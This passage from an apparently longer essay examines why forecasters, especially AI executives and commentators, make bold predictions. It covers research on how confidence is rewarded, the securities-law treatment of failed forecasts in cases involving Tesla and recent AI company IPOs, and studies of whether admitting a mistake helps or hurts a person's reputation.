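The middle row is probably the closest to public life, where people can usually look up an old prediction if they take the trouble. Most didn't. Only 44 per cent of participants ever paid for the information, although it cost a single ticket and each photograph could earn them two. Confidence also put them off checking: 53 per cent of those with a cautious adviser paid at least once, but only 35 per cent of those with a confident one. People who never paid moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 0.42 of the way towards a cautious one's. (They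 had chosen for themselves whether to pay, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.)

Even when information was free, people penalized misplaced confidence mainly in how they rated the adviser. A confident adviser who kept being wrong got worse ratings than an equally wrong cautious one, but was not clearly less persuasive. According to *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011), a blog post that quotes *New Scientist*, volunteers in another of Moore's experiments, who earned cash for guessing weights over eight rounds, preferred confident advice even to the point of forgiving a poor record.

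This doesn't explain why Kennedy's overconfident people kept their status after everyone had seen their results. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues suggested that it depends on whether the confidence was tied to a specific claim. They asked 444 people to choose a partner for a quiz about facial expressions, with a $50 draw at stake. Half of them read a statement from each candidate. One candidate claimed to have done better in the practice round than the vast majority of people, and the other expected to be below average. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked about topics such as where they came from. The confident man spread his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke firmly, while the cautious man hunched forward, looked down and mumbled.

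Nearly 70 per cent chose the confident candidate in both versions. The participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40 per cent among those who had read the statements, but barely changed, at 67 per cent, among those who had watched the videos. The result was much the same with 201 people and a different quiz, and the pattern was similar when women played the candidates.

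The man in the video had said nothing false because he had made no claim about the quiz. In a later experiment, the team clearly linked a candidate's confident manner to a claim about performance, and that candidate was penalized for being wrong. The protection therefore seems to come from deniability, and body language is just one way to get it.

Vague words are probably another, although these experiments didn't test them. Even a precise prediction about AI usually can't be checked until years later, when few of the original listeners are still paying attention. Sometimes only the company has the figures, as with Dario Amodei's claim about Anthropic's code.

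### What it pays to be bold

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in his 2001 book *Public Intellectuals* that readers can rarely judge the quality of what professors write about public affairs and seldom check later whether it was right, while a professor who gets it wrong can return to a secure academic job. Paul Ehrlich, who kept his standing among scientists for half a century, fits this description well. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that people who don't track forecasts rely on signs such as fame, a respected employer or a richly detailed story, and that these may accompany worse accuracy.

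A commentator's incentive to make a bold claim depends heavily on whether anyone will check it. Suppose the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If it comes true, she gains 10 points, in whatever mix of money and attention she values. If it fails, she loses 10 points, but only if someone checks. A hedged claim would earn her 1 point whatever happens.

If there is a one in ten chance that someone checks her claim, she can expect to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2 from being right and lose 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from being wrong. The bold claim therefore gains her 1.2 on average, which is more than she would get from hedging, even though the claim is four times as likely to be wrong as right. If the chance of a check rises to one in two, her expected loss from being wrong rises to 4, and she loses 2 on average. She should switch to hedging once the chance of a check passes one in eight.

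Listeners can use the same calculations to judge how much evidence a bold claim provides. If claims are always checked, a speaker gains more from boldness than from hedging only when they think the claim is more than 55 per cent likely to be true. If the chance of a check is one in ten, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent. Listeners should therefore believe the same confident sentence much less when checks are rare.

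Competition adds to the incentive to sound certain. In *Leadership & overconfidence* (2023), Moore and Bazerman describe a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to appear more confident than their rivals. If more confident rivals take half of what our commentator could earn by hedging, the bold claim stays attractive until the chance that someone checks it reaches almost 19 per cent.

Some claims are also more likely to be checked than others. In the weight-guessing study, people were less inclined to pay for information about confident advisers, which would make boldness safer than calculated. But a famous bold claim can attract critics who enjoy checking it, as Dan Luu and a hostile Reddit forum did with Zitron's. Journalists have also diligently recorded Musk's dates for self-driving cars, so a lack of checking can't be the main reason he keeps his audience.

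### Looking well informed

More checking may not make experts more honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows why with a model of an expert who has some private information and wants to look well informed. Listeners compare the expert's report with what happens and adjust their opinion of the expert. The expert typically does not want to report the information truthfully, and even listeners who understand this can work out only part of it.

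Suppose everyone thinks that a new AI model is 90 per cent likely to be late. An analyst's source, who is right 70 per cent of the time, says it will be on time. Combining the two, she should still think the model is about 79 per cent likely to be late. If she reports what her source said, and listeners judge her by the result, she will probably look badly informed. She does better by agreeing with everyone else, but then her listeners don't learn what her source said, which is the only evidence she had that they didn't.

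Here the fear of looking wrong leads the forecaster to conform rather than make a bold claim. If opinion had been evenly divided, her source would have made an on-time release 70 per cent likely, and she would have gained by saying so. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory and did find that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

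They also found two things that the standard theory had not predicted. Many people told the truth even when it was against their interest, and the people judging them gave too much credit for reports that turned out to be accurate and too much blame for those that did not.

Concern for credibility can also restrain people who would profit from hype. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint investment in which the leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often gained more than they did if it went ahead. To keep their credibility, leaders sometimes held back advice to invest, even when investing might have been profitable. An executive who needs the same listeners next year has a similar reason for restraint, though the reason is weaker for one who can always find new listeners.

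### One spectacular success

Overreacting to a single result misleads people most when the forecast event was rare. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in 2010 that someone who correctly calls a rare event may well be a poor forecaster overall, because of the kind of person who makes such calls.

Suppose a group of 1,000 commentators contains 900 who are careful and 100 who are reckless. The careful ones predict a market crash only when they see strong evidence, and in a year when a crash comes, 5 per cent of them have predicted it. Half of the reckless ones predict a crash every year, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, 45 careful commentators and 50 reckless ones have predicted it. The reckless commentators are a tenth of the group but more than half of those who appear to have foreseen the crash.

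The result depends on how many forecasters are reckless. If only 10 of the 1,000 were, they would make about a tenth of the successful calls, and the successful callers as a group would deserve some respect. Listeners usually can't know how many are reckless, but they can look up what a particular forecaster said in the years when nothing happened. If the AI boom ends in a crash next year, television producers will look for people who predicted it, and some of those people will have predicted a crash every year.

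Tetlock's experts followed the same pattern. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous fifty years, but that their "batting averages" were clearly worse than foxes'. Audiences remember the far-sighted predictions, and a hedgehog who has made one can cite it with every later forecast.

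### What the arithmetic leaves out

Few real people decide what to say by comparing payoffs, as the commentator in the example does. Many hedgehogs sincerely believe their one big idea. But audiences can still reward confidence when nobody is faking it. If 100 honest experts differ in how sure they are and producers invite the five surest, viewers will see five sincere but overconfident people.

Other speakers are trying to bring about what they predict. Before the 2012 American election, the commentator Dick Morris forecast a landslide for Mitt Romney and insisted that he was relying on the polls. A week after Romney lost, in a clip that WNYC Studios replayed during the 2016 campaign, Morris said that Romney's supporters had been losing heart and that he had felt it was his "duty" to say what he said. He also maintained that he had believed it at the time. Tetlock told the same programme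 that political pundits hope to make an outcome more likely by predicting it. A forecast made for that reason may serve its purpose even if it turns out to be wrong.

The arithmetic also holds only if listeners punish the errors they know about. Loyal listeners may not. Zitron's supporters, for example, explained his misses for him. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that accuracy is only a small part of what people want from pundits. In his view, audiences also enjoy clever commentary and like to be associated with an impressive person who has a clear position. Hedgehogs suit them because they are easy to understand and classify. Hanson also thinks that companies often prefer managers who promise too much, because they push their teams harder after falling behind.

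The arithmetic leaves out any penalty for admitting a mistake. Investors might also be expected to care more about accuracy than fans do, because they have money riding on a forecast. But Hanson's experience with businesses was not encouraging. When he tried to sell firms on internal markets in which employees would forecast sales and completion dates, they usually agreed that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but still weren't interested. He had also heard from a well-connected reporter that a large media company in Washington had recently abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. That story is second-hand, and Hanson had a product to sell. Still, if he is right, making old predictions easier to look up will do little good unless readers begin to think less of the people who got them wrong.

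## What do the law and investors do when an executive's forecast fails?

Unlike most of an executive's listeners, investors can sue. American securities law lets them recover losses caused by a false statement about something important, if the speaker was extremely reckless or knew it was false. Investors suing over a failed forecast have to show that something was wrong with it when the executive made it, not just that it failed, and Congress and the courts have made that difficult.

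### The safe harbour

In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" for predictions by companies whose shares already trade publicly. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers financial projections, plans for future products and the assumptions behind them. A company can defeat a private lawsuit by showing that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make results differ from the forecast. Even without such warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

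Because a company needs only one of these defences, an executive who gives proper warnings may be protected even if they privately expect to miss the date. Congress seems to have intended this, since a 1995 congressional report quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss tells courts to examine only the warning and not the speaker's state of mind. But a company can't rely on a warning that a problem might arise when it already has, and the safe harbour doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, from bringing its own case.

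Executives don't have to list the risks when they make a forecast aloud. Someone only has to say that the statement is forward-looking, that results could differ materially, and that a written document has the details. That is why calls with investors usually open with a legal warning, which is already on the record when Elon Musk gives a date for robotaxis.

The safe harbour does not cover statements about the present. In a 2001 survey, the law firm Paul Weiss counted 14 decisions in 15 months in which courts refused protection because the company had described a present or past fact. When Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that his forecast about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, he was describing the present, so the safe harbour would not have protected him even if Anthropic had been a public company.

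Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", optimism they consider too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. An executive is fairly safe calling a product revolutionary, but needs one of the other defences after saying it will earn $10 billion next year. The doctrine makes sense in a lawsuit, since nobody can prove that a product was not revolutionary, but it also gives executives a reason to leave out the numbers and dates that people would need to check their predictions.

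### Does a company have to correct itself?

Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed a safety test, and later discovers that an employee misread the results. The announcement was wrong when the company made it, so courts generally expect the company to correct it, an obligation known as the duty to correct.

Suppose a company forecasts in good faith that it will release a model in June, but by April its engineers know they need another year. The forecast was reasonable when made, so the company has no legal duty to correct it. Whether it has a duty to update the forecast depends partly on where investors sue. The federal appeals court in Chicago has rejected such a duty, while some other federal appeals courts have recognised a narrow one. The safe-harbour statute doesn't create one.

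An executive can therefore often say nothing when a predicted date passes without breaking the law. Many companies revise their financial forecasts early, partly because a surprise would hurt the share price more and partly because they can't sell shares while hiding important bad news. But a prediction about superhuman AI is rarely tied so directly to a company's next set of accounts.

### Musk's forecasts in court

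Tesla has tested these rules more than once. In 2017 Musk and the company said Tesla would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year, a rate it reached about six months late. Investors sued, but their case was dismissed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in January 2021. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the judges held that the safe harbour can protect ambitious goals even when they rest on assumptions about present facts. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the target was unreasonable, but that alone did not prove fraud.

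In a later suit, investors challenged what Musk and Tesla said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Musk sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares in that period (Insurance Journal, 2024). A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected by the safe harbour, too general to sue over, or not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024).

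The investors lost again on appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), but the judges did not rely on the safe harbour. They treated at least four of the eight disputed statements about timelines as opinions. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. The investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved his dates. They pointed to letters in which Tesla had described its software more modestly to California regulators, but Tesla had told the regulators only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that the timeline was impossible.

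Musk's long run of missed dates didn't help the investors much, because the judges were asking what he believed. It suggested that his beliefs about self-driving were unreliable, but the investors had to show that he didn't believe what he said. They had to do this without seeing his emails, since investors usually can't demand internal documents until their case survives a motion to dismiss. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer counted in his favour. His share sales didn't prove a motive, partly because he needed cash to buy Twitter.

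In January 2026 the panel refused to rehear the case, which left the dismissal in place, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The decision does not bind later courts, and the judges never ruled on whether Musk's dates were reasonable. Musk is not exempt from securities law, though. A jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's investors during the buyout. When he asked the judge to throw out the verdict, the judge said it was "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements, as Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout* reported. Those statements concerned a deal already under way, so jurors could compare them with the facts at the time.

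Car owners and regulators have done better than Tesla's shareholders, largely because they have to prove different things. Under California's consumer laws, a case depends mainly on whether an advertisement was likely to mislead an ordinary buyer, and much less on whether the seller was sincere. Owners have also challenged a claim about the present, that their cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a large group of California owners to sue together. Owners were still pursuing such claims that December, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*.

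In December 2025, two weeks after Tesla beat its shareholders in the Ninth Circuit, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. The department didn't have to show that any investor had lost money. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. In response, it changed what it told customers, which the shareholders had not achieved in almost three years of litigation. In February 2026 the department said it would not impose the suspension.

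### Selling shares for the first time

The safe harbour does not apply to a forecast "made in connection with an initial public offering" (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. People who buy shares in an IPO can also sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The law professor Amanda Rose argues that the exclusion keeps managers from making almost any public projections during IPOs, and that this harms reasonable investors.

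This matters in 2026 because major AI companies are going public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had confidentially filed for its own IPO by midyear.

In Anthropic's video for investors, Amodei said, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This wording is legally cautious because he presented the claim as an opinion, made it conditional and gave no date. His 2025 forecast about code was much more specific, with a number and a deadline.

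But investors can't value a company without a forecast, so someone else has to provide one. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, which no disclosure could confirm. The IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price were relying on a very ambitious prediction, and Amodei can say he never made it if it fails.

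Despite the exclusion, companies can still use an older doctrine developed by judges, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can protect them from liability for a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) advises companies to include such warnings because private firms can use the doctrine too. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), risk warnings take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that no insurer could cover the damage from an AI disaster.

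Nolan thinks the risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing may be the wildest ever from a company going public, whereas Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. They are probably both right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic usually says.

Now that Anthropic is public, its executives can use the safe harbour for new predictions that aren't connected with the IPO, so a bold forecast in 2027 will have more legal protection than one made while they were selling the shares. The SEC could change the rule for later IPOs, since the statute lets it make exceptions. Its chair, Paul Atkins, announced a review of the IPO process in May 2026 and asked for "bold and creative" ideas, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026). If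 the SEC extended the safe harbour to IPOs, investors would probably hear more numbers from executives, but would have less recourse when the numbers were wrong.

SpaceX has tried to make lawsuits harder in another way, with bylaws that forbid shareholders to sue as a class in either a Texas court or private arbitration. This ban could matter more than any rule about forecasts. If 100,000 people each lose $2,000, they can easily find a lawyer for their combined $200 million loss, but hardly any of them would pay for a fraud case alone. Labaton, a law firm that represents such investors, notes that class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, while SEC enforcement returned $345 million.

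SpaceX shareholders can still sue on the company's behalf, but only if they own at least 3 per cent of it, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh calls the whole arrangement "an elaborately engineered class-action waiver". It became practical after the SEC stopped objecting to mandatory arbitration in September 2025. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, then barred its companies from forcing internal corporate claims into arbitration, although Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that federal law might override the ban. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect investors to challenge SpaceX's rules, which no court had tested when the company went public.

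### Forecasts that come due every quarter

Investors can punish a missed forecast without a lawsuit by selling their shares. This works best with earnings guidance, the estimates many public companies give of their revenue or profit over the next few months. Guidance has an exact number and a deadline, and dozens of analysts check it against the published accounts on the day they come out. If Musk's robotaxi forecasts had been like earnings guidance, he would have had to report a number every three months from 2019 onwards.

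Directors seem to notice these errors as well. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives of poorly performing companies were more likely to lose their jobs if the company's earnings forecasts had been inaccurate. This held whether the forecasts were too high or too low, so boards were not simply punishing executives for falling short of their forecasts. The researchers think directors treat accuracy as a sign of how well a chief executive can anticipate events. Another possible explanation is that a company in turmoil is both hard to forecast and likely to change its leader anyway.

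The pattern appeared mainly among chief executives with less secure jobs, which makes it less relevant to the leaders of AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust chooses most of the directors. People who bought shares in November could sell them if Amodei's forecasts kept failing, but they couldn't vote him out.

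Frequent measurement also has drawbacks. When John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper, about 80 per cent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Such cuts can make a forecast come true even if it wasn't a good one. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter (WilmerHale, 2026). This would reduce the pressure on managers, but investors would have to wait longer to learn that a forecast had failed.

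How a company explains a bad result may matter too. *Mea Culpa* (Lee, Peterson and Tiedens, 2004) studied the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years. Companies that blamed bad results on internal causes they could control had higher share prices a year later than those that blamed outside events. The paper argues that such explanations make managers seem in control.

This suggests an AI company might gain by saying "we underestimated how hard this was" instead of citing a chip shortage. But 14 companies is a small sample, and the ones that accepted blame may already have known how to fix the problem. They were also explaining business results, which isn't quite the same as admitting a forecast was wrong.

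### Forecasts that raise money

A bold forecast can also help a company even when it fails. Sociologists who study expectations about technology argue that such predictions help bring people and money together. Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. An engineer says something will be possible, funders and rivals begin to plan for it, and soon everyone in the field feels obliged to deliver it. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers used it to set their schedules, partly because they assumed their competitors were doing the same.

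Musk's dates were wrong, but his forecasts probably helped Tesla attract the engineers and money behind its robotaxi service. That benefited Tesla and perhaps the public. It did little for the customers who paid early for Tesla's software, or for any more careful competitor that couldn't raise money because its dates were less exciting.

Some investors expect executives to exaggerate and allow for it, as defenders of such forecasts argue. Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the IPO implied, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). But the shares still sold at the full price. The buyers who discount a forecast least are willing to pay the most, and before a company is listed, doubters can do little except stay away. Even after listing, some buyers can't act on their doubts. Tech Times notes that index funds had to buy SpaceX within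 ten trading days, whatever their managers thought of it.

Discounting also hurts honest executives. Suppose investors have learned that AI products take twice as long as promised. If an executive expects to finish in two years and says so, they will expect four, so she has to say one year to make them expect two. Investors may end up with the right date on average, but they can no longer tell a careful forecaster from an exaggerator by their forecasts alone.

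Shareholders can avoid some of this by paying executives for results. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion, which he receives in stages as the company meets its targets. One target is a million robotaxis in service, the number he had predicted for 2020. In January 2026 SpaceX made him a more generous grant of 1.3 billion shares. These depend on putting data centres in space and a million people on Mars, but Texas Lawbook reports that he can already vote with them.

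## What does it cost to admit being wrong?

Courts and investors rarely force executives to admit that a forecast failed, so those who admit it have usually chosen to, and their choice must depend partly on what they expect to lose. Psychologists have studied these losses mostly among scientists, because during the 2010s other teams repeated psychology experiments and could not reproduce many published findings, and the original researchers had to decide how to respond. They were in much the same position as a forecaster who has missed a deadline, because others had checked what they said would happen.

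### Scientists whose findings failed

Fetterman and Sassenberg surveyed 281 published scientists for *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015). The scientists imagined that their own or someone else's finding had failed to replicate, and estimated the damage to the researcher's reputation. They expected more damage when the finding was their own, and less if the researcher admitted being wrong.

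The public may be even more generous. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result. The participants rated X's ability, X's ethics and how likely the result was to be true, then rated all three again after each of eight versions of what happened next.

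When another team confirmed the result, X's ratings rose by 0.27 standard deviations for ability and 0.28 for ethics. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary from person to person.) When X repeated the experiment, failed to get the same result and published that failure, they rose by 0.26 and 0.44. Admitting the failure raised X's perceived ability about as much as having the result confirmed, and raised X's perceived ethics more. When X dismissed the failed attempt, the ratings fell by 0.34 and 0.29. These effects are modest. The largest, 0.44, is about nine-tenths of a point on a scale from −6 to +6.

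Ebersole and his colleagues also asked 313 psychology researchers the same questions, and they mostly agreed with the public. But the researchers thought a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, certain results, even though they considered the second a better scientist. Approval in a survey like this doesn't guarantee a university job.

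In *Facets of Trust in Science* (2024), Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues repeated the survey with 564 people in Austria, where trust in science is comparatively low. The table shows how much ratings differed, in standard deviations, from those given when the researcher had simply published the finding.

| What happened next | Competence | Ethics | Truth of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team's attempt failed, with no response described | −0.51 | −0.31 | −0.53 |
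| It failed, and the researcher criticised the other team and dismissed its results | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.59 |
| It failed, and the researcher agreed that the finding might be wrong | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.51 |
| It failed, and the researcher ran a new study to find out why | +0.33 | +0.47 | −0.17 |
| The researcher's own second attempt failed, and the researcher published it | −0.14 | +0.14 | −0.42 |
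| The researcher's own second attempt failed, and the researcher dismissed it | −0.73 | −0.72 | −0.66 |

To participants, a researcher who agreed with the critics seemed almost as competent as before the failure, and more ethical. But they trusted the finding about as little as when they read of no response.

The Austrians were less impressed than the Americans by a researcher who published a failure that nobody else had found. In both countries, the change in the researcher's reputation was smaller than 0.20, which Brohmer's team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. This is the closest case in either survey to volunteering a missed prediction, and the results differ between the two countries, so the surveys offer little guidance on whether to do it.

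Each participant in these surveys rated every response, so it was fairly obvious which one was supposed to look admirable. Five later experiments, with 2,420 Americans in total, avoided this by showing each person only one response. Participants read an invented news report about a professor whose discovery had failed in another laboratory. The professor either said "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", insisted that the effect was real, or had no comment. People trusted the professor who admitted the mistake most. In the fifth experiment, the reporter hadn't contacted the silent professor. Admitting the mistake still did better than silence, and insisting that the effect was real did worse.

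The gains from admitting a mistake were less consistent when participants decided whether the government should fund the professor's research. In two of the three experiments that included this question, support for funding was higher when the professor admitted being wrong than when the professor said nothing. In one of those two, support was no higher after an admission than after a refusal to admit the mistake.

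### Humility and belief

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues studied intellectual humility, an awareness that one's knowledge might be limited or wrong. This is a broader quality than willingness to admit a mistake. Across five studies with 2,034 people, participants trusted humble scientists more than arrogant ones. In one experiment, people read about a doctor researching long COVID. A colleague described her to some readers as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and to others as "not afraid to assert what she knows". The first group rated her trustworthiness at 6.43 out of 7, and the second at 5.62.

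A third group read neither remark and gave the doctor 6.17. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from lower ratings for the self-assured doctor, and the humble doctor's small lead over the neutral one could have been due to chance. In the next experiment, about a psychologist, the humble version did clearly better than the neutral one. In another, 36 per cent of participants asked for information about a diet when the climate scientist recommending it seemed humble, compared with 21 per cent when the scientist seemed arrogant.

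The last study tested ways scientists could express humility by showing 679 people versions of an interview with a researcher who had found benefits in taking a break from social media. None of the humble versions clearly raised trust above the neutral version, perhaps because trust was already over 6 out of 7 in every version. When the researcher described the limits of the results, belief in the research fell from 5.39 to 4.89.

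That fall seems reasonable, since a scientist who describes the limits of a result gives people a reason to believe it less. But it would lose money for an executive whose company is raising funds on a forecast. Listeners might like the executive better for expressing doubt and still decide not to invest.

### Politicians and apologies

Public figures who apologise for offensive remarks seem to get much less credit. In *Does apologizing work?*, the political scientist Richard Hanania tested this by showing people different versions of real controversies. One was about Senator Rand Paul's comments on civil rights. Some participants read an account in which he seemed to apologise, and others read that he had accused his critics of unfair political attacks. The apology made no difference to whether people would vote for him.

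The other controversy was over comments Larry Summers made about women in science and engineering while he was president of Harvard. Women and liberals who read that he had apologised were more likely to want him to face consequences than those who read that he had stood firm. The effects on other groups were smaller or absent.

Mediaite's *Trump Never Apologizes, Biden Rarely Does* reports that women and liberals were also about six percentage points less likely to vote for Paul if he apologised. But the survey had only a little over 500 participants, according to Greer (2015), *A New Study May Prove Trump Is Right To Never Apologize*. If half of them were women, about 125 women read each version, and a gap of six points or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that apologies don't help much, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

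The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also concluded that political apologies tend not to help the person apologizing. According to the blog Samizdata, the first of two studies described in his book *This Is Not Normal* also used the Paul and Summers controversies. It may be the same experiment as Hanania's, so people who cite both Hanania and Sunstein could be counting some of the evidence twice. Sunstein called his 2019 paper on the subject "preliminary evidence and speculations".

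An apology for bad service can also backfire. Halperin, Ho and colleagues, in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The best apology included a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies did worse than sending nothing, especially when a customer had received several. Unlike almost all the other studies, this one measured the behaviour of real customers. It also suggests a problem for Elon Musk, who has repeatedly admitted that a date was wrong and then given another. People may take such an admission as candid at first but give it less weight each time he repeats it.

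### Backing down in front of investors

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied people more like AI executives, 84 entrepreneurs who pitched their companies to investors in a competition and then answered questions for two minutes. Only 20 changed their position when an investor challenged it. The paper describes these 20 as 5.87 times more likely to reach the final than the others.

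That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference. Judging by the published numbers, 11 of the 20 entrepreneurs who backed down reached the final (55 per cent), compared with 11 of the 64 who didn't (17 per cent). Those who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to get through. They may also have succeeded for reasons other than backing down. In one example, an entrepreneur selling insoles agreed with an investor that the company might do better to make shoes. Investors may like founders who take their advice, and good founders may be quicker to recognise good advice.

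The team then tested the idea on 311 people recruited online. They read about an entrepreneur who had left labour costs out of his profit forecast and either corrected it or insisted that it was right. On seven-point scales, they gave the one who corrected it 5.13 for intelligence, compared with 3.97 for the one who didn't. But they gave him only 4.50 for confidence, compared with 5.65. Overall, they were more willing to send him through to the next round. (The paper twice states the finding backwards, in its overview and again in its discussion, but the ratings are clear.)

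Whether backing down helps seems to depend on the job. Another 186 people chose between two candidates who had been in a debate, one of whom had changed his position when the moderator produced contrary facts. When hiring an engineer, 73 per cent chose the candidate who had backed down, compared with 49 per cent when hiring a motivational speaker. In a similar experiment, backing down helped aspiring judges more than aspiring politicians.

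Readers have reason to question the paper because one of its four authors was Francesca Gino. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four other studies, The Harvard Crimson reported. It also recommended an audit of her other work. Gino's lawyer called the investigation a "charade". Harvard later moved to revoke her tenure, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Unprecedented punishment for Harvard behavioral scientist accused of falsifying data* (2025).

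The 2019 paper was not among the four studies, and the journal does not seem to have corrected or retracted it. In 2023 six researchers asked Gino's 143 co-authors to report who had collected the data for each of 138 papers, including this one. Their website, Many Co-Authors, publishes the answers without vetting them, so the answers alone can't clear a paper. John's team also posted its data online, so other people can rerun the calculations but can't see how the data were collected.

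The paper is best treated as suggestive until someone independently repeats its experiments. Its finding that people who back down look more intelligent fits the surveys of scientists, in which Gino had no part. The finding that they also look less confident has less independent support, though it is hardly surprising.

### Why the results differ

The experiments in which admission helped mostly concern factual mistakes, whereas Paul and Summers were in trouble for remarks that people found offensive. Admitting a factual mistake shows that someone can learn, while apologising for an offensive remark confirms that it was offensive and may leave people wondering whether the speaker still believes it. In 2004 Peter Kim and three colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial worked better after a failure of integrity.

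John and colleagues found a similar difference with a single topic. They asked 645 people to judge someone who had changed position on whether capital punishment deters crime. When the question was about the evidence, and the person had seen a study that contradicted their view, changing position raised ratings of their judgement from 3.81 to 4.72 out of 7. When it was about personal opinion, and the person had only learned that someone else disagreed, changing position lowered the ratings from 4.60 to 3.74.

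Forecasters often turn their factual claims about AI into moral ones, which makes a failed forecast harder to admit. A commentator who has spent years calling AI executives liars can't easily concede that their product improved, and a campaigner who has urged people to give up their careers to prevent a catastrophe can't treat getting the date wrong as a technical detail. Tamar Kreps and two colleagues reported in 2017 that people saw leaders who abandoned a position as more hypocritical if they had defended it on moral rather than practical grounds.

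Changing their minds doesn't always hurt politicians, either. Henderson and colleagues found in 2025 that people of differing political views rated politicians who admitted being wrong as more competent than those who refused. So the poor results for Paul and Summers probably have more to do with the kind of mistake than with a general penalty for backing down.

The cost also depends on the audience. Readers of an invented story about Researcher X have no reason to want X to fail, but nearly everyone who follows Ed Zitron or Sam Altman already has an opinion of them. Opponents can use an admission as proof that they were right, while supporters who defended the forecast look foolish. Summers lost support among liberals and women, who were probably more likely to have objected to his remarks in the first place. Ebersole and colleagues say they didn't test the effect of rival camps, and nobody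 seems to have tested it with AI forecasts.

Executives have several audiences. Engineers may respect an honest correction, but new recruits and investors may want someone who sounds certain, though shares in companies that accept blame for bad results have tended to do better. Executives can reduce the risk by choosing which mistakes to admit, as Altman did over jobs.

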